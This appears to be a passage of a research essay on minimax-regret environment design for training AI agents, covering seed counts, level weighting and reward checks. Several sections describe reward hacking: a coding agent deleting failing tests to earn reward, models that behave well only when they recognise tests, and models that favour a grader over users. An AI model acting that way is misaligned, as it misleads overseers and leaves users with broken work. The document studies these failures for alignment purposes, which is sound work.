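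An average return can hide individual mazes where the agent does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for these with 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese, but they tested only one agent per setting. A proper test would repeat this for every seed.

Random seeds are the main source of noise. Suppose the probability of taking A varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2. Unlocking C should lower this probability by 0.22. With 5 seeds in each condition, a 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±0.29, too wide to distinguish this effect from zero. It narrows to about ±0.19 with 10 seeds and ±0.13 with 20. Furelos-Blanco et al. and Obando-Ceron et al. used five seeds, which was enough for the large differences they report but might not be here.

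A prediction of no change is harder to confirm, since a wide interval that includes zero is also consistent with a sizable change. The tester should choose a margin in advance, such as half the effect of unlocking C, and require the whole interval to lie within that margin of zero. With the same variation between seeds, 80 seeds per condition give an interval of about ±0.06. Running that many seeds is practical in a room with two levels. In the mazes, a regret-based run took 80 minutes or more on one high-end graphics processor, so 80 seeds for each of six conditions would take at least 640 hours.

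### Adding duplicates and unsolvable levels

Exact copies of a level should have no effect on a regret-maximising adversary. If they do, there are at least three possible causes. Copies may use up the search budget, in which case a larger budget should shrink the effect. They may crowd other levels out of the store, which a larger store would fix. Or the adversary may receive a bonus for spreading its choices, in which case the effect should grow with the logarithm of the number of copies. The experiments on the share of distinguishing levels are only indirect evidence, since lowering the share adds mazes of the same kind rather than exact copies.

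Unsolvable levels should have no effect either. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues varied the proportion of solvable problems. When they generated mazes and tasks independently, 2.7% of the problems were solvable, because most tasks involved objects that the maze didn't contain. When they chose tasks to fit the objects in the maze, 83.4% were solvable. With this change, domain randomization went from solving almost none of the test problems to solving about 92%, similar to the regret-based methods. Level replay and ACCEL gained only about 1% to 3%.

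This comes close to the predicted result, but the change also affected which solvable problems the agents saw. A cleaner test would keep the solvable levels fixed, mix in sealed ones, and record what fraction of the stored levels is unsolvable. If sealed levels remain in the store, the regret estimates are wrong, because true regret on those levels is zero. If the store is clean but performance still falls, the likely cause is search wasted on unsolvable levels. When 2.7% of problems are solvable, the generator must produce about 37 problems for each solvable one, compared with 1.2 when 83.4% are. Giving both conditions the same number of solvable problems would show whether this explains the difference.

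### Adding levels that look alike

For the two forks, the exact rule predicts a probability of taking A between 0.40 and 0.75. Tossing a coin at the forks gives an expected regret of 3, so any policy whose regret in the room is also at most 3 satisfies the rule.

Beukman and colleagues note that chance and the network's initialization usually decide which of several minimax regret policies training finds. The spread between seeds is therefore as important as the average, since a tester who reported only the mean could miss that the agents had scattered across the whole range.

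The six-level game is the most direct version of this test, and it was run with exact regret and 50 seeds. Less accurate regret estimates may weaken the effect. If an agent's probability in the room stays near 0.56 after the forks are added, the adversary is probably still playing levels 1 and 2, which an ideal adversary would stop doing. That departure from the rule would benefit the designer. A probability outside the range would suggest that the agent had failed to learn or was losing what it had learned.

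### Adding an action and swapping the benchmark

Unlocking door C tests directly for menu dependence, because under the exact rule it should shift the agent from A towards B. But a new action also changes how the agent explores and adds an output to its network, and either change could alter its behaviour. A dummy door E, which returns 0 on level 1 and 7 on level 2, can control for this. It is not the best door on either level, so it leaves the benchmark unchanged and the ideal agent still takes A with probability 0.56. The tester should compare agents with door C to agents with door E, rather than to agents with only two doors.

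If C and E have the same effect, the cause is the extra action rather than the benchmark. If neither has any effect, the adversary may be using a benchmark that doesn't yet include C, which can happen when the benchmark is the highest return seen. An agent that often takes C has not learned the ideal policy, so its choices are weak evidence about menu dependence. The grid-world experiments provide no evidence on this, because the mouse had the same four moves throughout.

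The last change adds door C only to the solver that calculates the benchmark, leaving the agent with doors A and B. The agent's network, its actions and the levels stay the same, so a fall from 0.56 to 0.33 could come only from how the adversary measures regret. The benchmark swap in Keys and Chests is only indirect evidence of menu dependence, because one of the two benchmarks was less accurate. If unlocking C for the agent shifted its choice but counting C in the benchmark did not, the shift would probably come from exploration or from the larger network output. If both changes produced the predicted fall and the dummy door produced none, the training would have inherited the menu dependence of minimax regret, at least in this room.

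## Choosing the levels for alignment training

Designers who use domain randomization choose how often each level appears, while those who use a regret-maximising adversary choose which levels it may play. Under the exact minimax regret rule, adding a single level to the adversary's set can determine what the agent does, and designers have to choose that set before they know which wrong goal the agent might learn.

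Suppose a coding agent receives a program with a failing test, and its designers want it to fix the bug. On most tasks, fixing the bug is the easiest way to make the test pass, so ordinary training may never penalise the proxy goal of passing the test.

### Listing situations and separating goals

The designers start with the situations that could arise in deployment, such as large programs, unfamiliar languages, or permission to edit the tests. They usually have to list features and their possible values rather than individual levels, because six features with ten values each give a million levels. *PACE* points out that the space can also be continuous, so an agent trains on only a small subset of it. The generator or the adversary's edits must be able to produce everything on the list.

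The next group is levels that could separate the intended goal from proxies nobody has thought of. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it "goal-environment ambiguity" when two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere. A lemma in the paper shows that training in an ambiguous environment can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

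To reduce the ambiguity, designers can look for features that accompany success on every listed level and then vary them. Suppose the cheese always lies on a dish in the corner. Designers could add one level with the cheese and dish away from the corner, and another with the cheese in the corner but no dish. A mouse that goes to the dish, or to the corner if there is no dish, would still do perfectly on both. Only a level with no dish and the cheese outside the corner would expose it. With ten such features, there are 10 ways to change one, 45 to change two and 1,024 combinations in all, so designers who cannot cover every combination have to decide how complicated a proxy they want to catch.

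A level may also fail to help even when two goals differ on it. Suppose an agent's proxy goal is to write the shortest patch that passes the tests. If every shortest patch for some bug is also a correct fix, the agent does as well there as one with the intended goal, even though that agent might write a longer patch. A level can also reveal the problem in some agents with a given proxy but not in others. If two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them, one corner-seeking mouse may take that route and get the cheese, while another takes the other route and misses it.

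Testing trained agents can reveal proxies that the designers missed. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and aims to predict how an agent will behave in such environments from how it was trained. The paper also notes that researchers know little about the combined effect of several training stages. Levels that rule out a proxy in one stage may therefore fail to keep it out after the next stage.

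### Checking the reward

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward on distinguishing levels favours the intended goal, but they warn that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

Choosing levels by regret makes these errors more dangerous. Suppose a bug is too hard for the agent to fix, and the reward program checks only whether the remaining tests pass. Deleting the failing test gets a reward of 1, and every honest attempt gets 0. The benchmark return is then 1, so an honest agent has a regret of 1, and the adversary keeps choosing this level until the agent learns to delete tests. If domain randomization instead drew such tasks once in a thousand, honesty would lower the agent's average return by only 0.001.

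The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this kind of failure goal misspecification and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization. In one experiment it describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make them right more often. If an adversary finds distinguishing levels but the rewards on those levels are faulty, training on them replaces goal misgeneralization with goal misspecification.

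Designers can check a level by writing a few simple policies by hand, one for the intended goal and others for likely proxies, and confirming that the intended one gets the most reward. If nobody can say what the right reward is, it is safer to use the level only as a test, with people judging the agent's behavior.

The size of the rewards matters too. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* repeats Dennis and colleagues' guarantee that an agent in equilibrium solves every solvable level. This guarantee holds only if the gap between success and failure is wider than the spread of returns within either. At the fork, with a discount factor of 0.9, successes earn between 0.28 and 0.81. The condition fails because this spread of 0.53 is wider than the 0.28 gap between the lowest success and failure. With a discount factor of 0.999 and at most 128 steps,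 every success earns at least 0.88, so the condition holds.

### Levels that look alike

The designers then look for levels that the agent cannot tell apart but that need different actions. For example, the code is wrong in some bug reports, and the test is wrong in others. If the agent sees only the code and the test, no policy can be right on both kinds of level, and the adversary may choose only these levels.

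In a small level space, a program can group levels by what the agent observes and compare the best actions within each group. In a larger space, designers can train a second agent that also sees the hidden facts. If the second agent's regret decreases on levels where the first agent's stays high, missing information is the likely cause of the first agent's high regret.

The best remedy is to give the agent the information, for instance by including the program's specification. This works only if the agent will also have a specification after deployment. Otherwise, it learns to rely on something it won't have.

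Designers could also drop some of the levels, but this amounts to deciding the policy by hand. If they drop every task with a faulty test, the agent learns to trust tests, and it will change correct code to pass any faulty test it meets. If designers can neither supply the information nor justify dropping the levels, a refined rule such as ReMiDi at least stops these levels from allowing bad behaviour on other levels that look different.

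### Fixing the benchmark and stating the guarantee

Halpern and Leung define minimax regret so that the menu used to calculate regret can differ from the set of options the decision maker chooses from. Designers can therefore fix that menu as the benchmark before training and keep it unchanged when the agent gets a new tool.

Suppose they fix the benchmarks at 10 on level 1 and 8 on level 2 while only doors A and B are available, and then unlock C. A's largest regret is still 4 and B's is still 5. C has a regret of 10 on level 1 and −2 on level 2, where it beats the benchmark, so the rule still picks A. With fixed benchmarks, each policy's score depends only on its own returns, so adding a policy cannot reorder the others and the menu dependence disappears.

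A fixed benchmark becomes outdated. If the agent can see the level number and earns 8 on level 2, its measured regret is zero, so the adversary is not rewarded for pushing it towards C's return of 10. The benchmark also still determines whether the agent takes A or B. Recording the benchmark makes that influence visible, and the record should include the solver or antagonist, the tools it could use and the number of attempts it had. When designers update the benchmark, they can repeat the controlled tests for menu dependence to see what changed.

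Any guarantee should name the level space as well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove theirs for shifts "within the specified level space", and deployment may go outside it. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the agent's largest regret on the listed levels is $m$, and a fraction $q$ of deployment consists of unlisted levels. The expected regret in deployment is then at most

$$(1-q)\,m + q.$$

With $m = 0.1$ and $q = 0.02$, the bound is 0.118. It is this small only because no failure can cause a loss greater than 1. If an unlisted failure could cause a loss of 100, the bound would be about 2.1.

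### Too few levels or too many

A level space that is too small leaves out failures. If the designers list only level 1, door B looks strictly worse than door A, although it returns twice as much as A on level 2. Narrow training can also reduce skill. When Liu and colleagues had their language model write environments for two kinds of skill instead of six, its best average score on their eight tests was 53.7, compared with 58.3 for all six.

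If the level space is too large, unlikely levels can determine the policy. Dominitz and Manski discuss a medical example that shows how strong this effect can be. A doctor who doesn't know the probability that a patient is ill must choose between monitoring and surgery. Suppose monitoring is worth 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if not, and surgery is worth 0.7 either way. Surgery is better if the probability of illness is above 0.3.

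If the doctor considers probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4, the largest regret is 0.1 for monitoring and 0.2 for surgery, so minimax regret favours monitoring. If the doctor considers every probability from 0 to 1, the largest regrets become 0.7 and 0.3, so minimax regret favours surgery. Only the two ends of the range affect the result. Dominitz and Manski observe that medical statistics usually allows the whole range, although they doubt that many clinicians consider all of it equally possible.

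They earlier advised using a "realistic" set of states, but they now concede that this does not remove the vagueness, because "realistic" is itself vague. A designer who must either include or exclude each level has no good way to handle a level that may or may not be realistic.

### Weighting doubtful levels

Dominitz and Manski's solution is to give each state $t$ a degree of membership $\mu(t)$ in the state space, between 0 and 1, an idea they take from fuzzy set theory. A degree of 0 means the state is impossible, and the classical theory allows only 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, degrees of membership don't have to add up to 1, so a designer can lower the degree of one level without raising any other.

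Membership-weighted minimax regret picks the policy with the smallest value of

$$\max_t\ \mu(t)\,\mathrm{Regret}(p,t).$$

In the medical example, the doctor could give full weight to probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4 and a weight of 0.2 to all others. The largest weighted regret is then 0.14 for monitoring and 0.2 for surgery, so the rule selects monitoring again. It selects surgery only when the weight on the other probabilities exceeds about 0.29.

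The same method works for the doors. Suppose all three are open and the designers are sure about two levels. A returns 10 in the first and 4 in the second, B returns 5 and 8, and C returns 0 and 10. The designers are unsure about a third level, where A returns 8, B returns 0 and C returns 8. The agent can't tell the three levels apart and must commit to one door.

| Weight of the doubtful level | Largest weighted regret of A | Of B | Of C | Choice |
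|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 10 | B |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 10 | B |
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 | 10 | A or B |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 | A |

B's regret on the doubtful level is 8, so its weighted regret there is 8 times the weight. This exceeds A's largest regret of 6 only when the weight is above 0.75, so the designers don't need to agree on an exact weight. If one proposes 0.2 and another 0.6, they still choose the same door.

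For an agent that can randomise, the change is gradual. The doubtful level has no effect up to a weight of 0.625, and the agent takes A a third of the time and B otherwise. Above that weight, it takes B less often. At full weight, it takes A and B with probability $10/23$ each and C with probability $3/23$.

To use the weights in training, the adversary multiplies its regret estimate on each level by that level's weight, and the agent can keep learning from unweighted reward. Multiplying all returns on a level by $\mu(t)$ would scale the regret there by the same factor, so the weighted rule is ordinary minimax regret with rescaled rewards. If the adversary plays level $t$ with probability $\lambda(t)$ in the equilibrium of the rescaled game, then playing it in proportion to $\lambda(t)\mu(t)$ gives an agent with unweighted reward the same incentives.

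### Three conditions for a reasonable rule

Dominitz and Manski propose three conditions for any rule that uses degrees of membership:

- **Respect for weak dominance:** if one option does at least as well as another in every state with positive membership, and better in some, it must rank at least as high.
- **Irrelevance of states with zero membership:** payoffs in impossible states must not affect the choice.
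- **Respect for degree of membership:** if the rule picks an option that is best in some state, it must still pick an option that is best there after the weight of that state rises.

Weighted minimax regret meets all three conditions. For the last one, suppose the chosen option is best in state $t$. Its regret there is zero, so raising the weight of $t$ leaves its score unchanged and cannot improve the score of any other option. Maximising the membership-weighted sum of payoffs also meets all three conditions. That rule picks door A at every weight in the example and has no menu dependence, but it counts duplicate levels separately.

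Weighted maximin, which multiplies returns by the weights and picks the option whose worst result is highest, respects dominance but can violate the other two conditions. If the doubtful level has a weight of 0, every door has a weighted return of 0 there, so all three doors have a worst result of 0 and tie, even though the level is supposedly impossible.

Even with positive weights, raising a level's weight can move the rule's choice away from the door that is best on that level. If we leave out the doubtful level and give level 1 a weight of 0.4, the worst weighted returns of A, B and C are 4, 2 and 0, so the rule picks A, the best door on level 1. At full weight, they are 4, 5 and 0, and it picks B. The choice changes because a low weight shrinks returns, which makes good ones look bad.

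Weighting the levels does not remove menu dependence. If C is locked and the doubtful level has a weight of 0.5, A's largest weighted regret is 4 and B's is 5, so the rule picks A. Unlocking C raises A's largest weighted regret to 6, so the rule picks B. Designers who want to avoid this switch still have to keep the benchmark fixed.

### Weights and evidence

Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, had earlier attached weights between 0 and 1 to probability distributions over states. If each distribution puts all its probability on a single state, their rule gives the same calculation as Dominitz and Manski's.

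In their example, a robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes falls down the stairs and breaks either one or ten. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. Continuing is worth 10,000 if one broke and −10,000 if ten did. Checking the box first is worth 5,001 or −4,999 in the same two cases, and going back is worth 0 in both. With equal weights, the robot checks because checking has the smallest maximum regret, 4,999.

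Now the robot learns that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The chance of this is 90% if one is broken and about 35% if ten are. Halpern and Leung multiply each weight by this likelihood and rescale so that the largest weight is 1. The weight of the ten-cupcake case falls to about 0.39, which lowers the largest weighted regret of continuing from 10,000 to about 3,900. The largest weighted regret of checking is still 4,999, so the robot continues.

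Designers could update their weights in the same way from logs of what a deployed agent encounters. Halpern and Leung stress that this only makes sense if the source of the observations stays stable. Deployment often changes as users find new uses for an agent. Under Dominitz and Manski's version of weighted minimax regret, someone who commits to a rule before seeing the data should not let the data change the weights at all. They consider this a natural way to design an algorithm. Designers can still reconsider the weights before they train the next version.

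### The situation nobody listed

However long the list, the agent may meet something that is not on it. Dominitz and Manski represent this with a residual state $r$, a catch-all for whatever the designers have not described. It has its own degree of membership, but nobody knows the payoffs there. They therefore assume only that the payoffs lie within some set $\Omega$. The score of a policy becomes

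$$\max\Big\{\max_t \mu(t)\,\mathrm{Regret}(p,t),\ \ \mu(r)\max_{\omega\in\Omega}\mathrm{Regret}_\omega(p)\Big\},$$

where $\mathrm{Regret}_\omega(p)$ is the regret of $p$ if the payoffs in the residual state are $\omega$.

Suppose only doors A and B are open, and the agent must commit to one. On the listed levels, the largest regrets are 4 for A and 5 for B, so the rule picks A. The designers consider B safer and think it would do better than A by 0 to 20 in a situation they have not foreseen. A's largest weighted regret in this residual state is then $20\mu(r)$, and B's is 0. The rule switches to B when $20\mu(r)$ exceeds 5, which happens when $\mu(r)$ exceeds 0.25.

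This is a form of the precautionary principle, which favours an option with well-understood consequences over one that could bring unpleasant surprises. Dominitz and Manski apply it to climate policy, where earlier minimax regret studies assumed that one of six climate models was correct. They admit that people may struggle to put a number on $\mu(r)$ and plan to study whether real decision makers find degrees of membership useful.

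An adversary cannot select the residual state, because nobody has described what the agent would see there. Designers can still use it to choose between finished policies, or to justify giving the agent a safe default such as stopping. For cases where no distinguishing level is available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, with some penalty for asking.

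### What a low weight can hide

Setting a level's weight too low can hide the failure that adversarial training is supposed to find. If a policy's largest weighted regret is $m$, its actual regret on level $t$ can be as high as $m/\mu(t)$. For example, if $m$ and $\mu(t)$ are both 0.01, regret on $t$ can be as high as 1, the maximum possible when returns lie between 0 and 1.

An agent that could recognise every level and learn the best behaviour on each would still have zero regret on all levels with positive weight, so the danger comes from imperfect training and from levels that look alike.

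The doubtful level could instead be a rare accident, where doors A and C return 0 and B returns −400. If the accident has a weight of 0.01, B's weighted regret there is 4. That is less than its weighted regret of 5 on level 1, so the rule still picks B. An adversary facing an agent that takes B therefore plays level 1, and the agent never experiences the accident in training. If the weight is 0.02, B's weighted regret on the accident is 8 and the rule picks A. Few people could say with confidence whether a rare event should have a weight of 0.01 or 0.02.

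Regret also doesn't distinguish a disaster from a missed opportunity. If A and C returned 400 on that level and B returned 0, all the regrets would be the same. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to measuring performance against the best case because an agent can fall far short of the optimum and still do some good. They use two other reference points. The baseline value is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, so anything below it is harmful. The orthogonal value, which is usually far lower, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase ends up slightly below the baseline. An outcome is more catastrophic the closer it comes to the orthogonal value.

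Designers can apply the baseline comparison to each level by recording what would happen if no agent acted. They can keep full weight on any level where a plausible policy does far worse than that, however unlikely the level is, and use low weights only where the worst outcome is a missed gain. They can also exclude policies that do serious harm on any listed level and apply minimax regret to the rest. Because excluding a policy may lower the benchmark, they should fix the benchmark before excluding any.

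### Text tasks written by a model

When a language model writes the training tasks, nobody can list every level in the level space. For Liu and colleagues' model, the space in principle includes any task that a program can express, but they note that in practice the model cannot write environments too complex to express in its context.

The tasks can also become repetitive. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues gave the model fresh documents in every round. For its games, these came from a collection of 10,000 mathematics and 5,000 science texts. Without fresh documents, the model wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row, and a measure of diversity fell from 0.68 to 0.04. In such a system, the source documents, the instructions and the model take the place of a list of levels, and a guarantee can cover only the tasks they produce. Designers should record all three as they would record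 the list.

Checking the reward becomes harder because the same model writes the task and the program that grades it. Liu and colleagues check that each environment runs. For tasks with tools, they also test the success criteria under several random seeds and have a language model confirm that some tool can meet each criterion. These checks catch broken tasks, but a task can pass and still reward the wrong behaviour, so people have to inspect a sample. If they examine 300 random tasks and find no faulty reward, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of tasks have one. They should also inspect the tasks with the highest estimated regret, because the adversary doesn't choose at random and a faulty reward can produce high regret.

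Weights have to apply to whole families of tasks, such as "the user asks the agent to hide an error", because nobody can weight each task separately. A family that looks unlikely may still deserve full weight if the possible harm is serious.

Text tasks also need to look real. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment test results. If a model can recognise artificial tasks, it can learn to behave well on those and differently elsewhere, so a guarantee over the artificial tasks would not cover deployment. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports that OpenAI improved results on several alignment tests by training on realistic scenarios that target traits such as truthfulness, but OpenAI's training data are not public. Samyani and Jozdien's replication worked on one open model but had much weaker effects on others, which they attribute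 mainly to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve.

No choice of levels rules out the proxy goal of seeking a high score from the grader. An agent with this goal can reach the benchmark on every level, because the grader determines the return. More varied tasks may even encourage this goal. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, since the same strategy works everywhere. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make such traits more common.

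Detecting a reward-seeker requires a test in which the grader rewards something other than the intended goal. Apollo Research and OpenAI built one by using invented documents to teach a model that its grader's preferences conflicted with what its users wanted or the law required, then checking which it tried to satisfy. Versions from later in training favored the grader's preferences more than earlier ones did. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.
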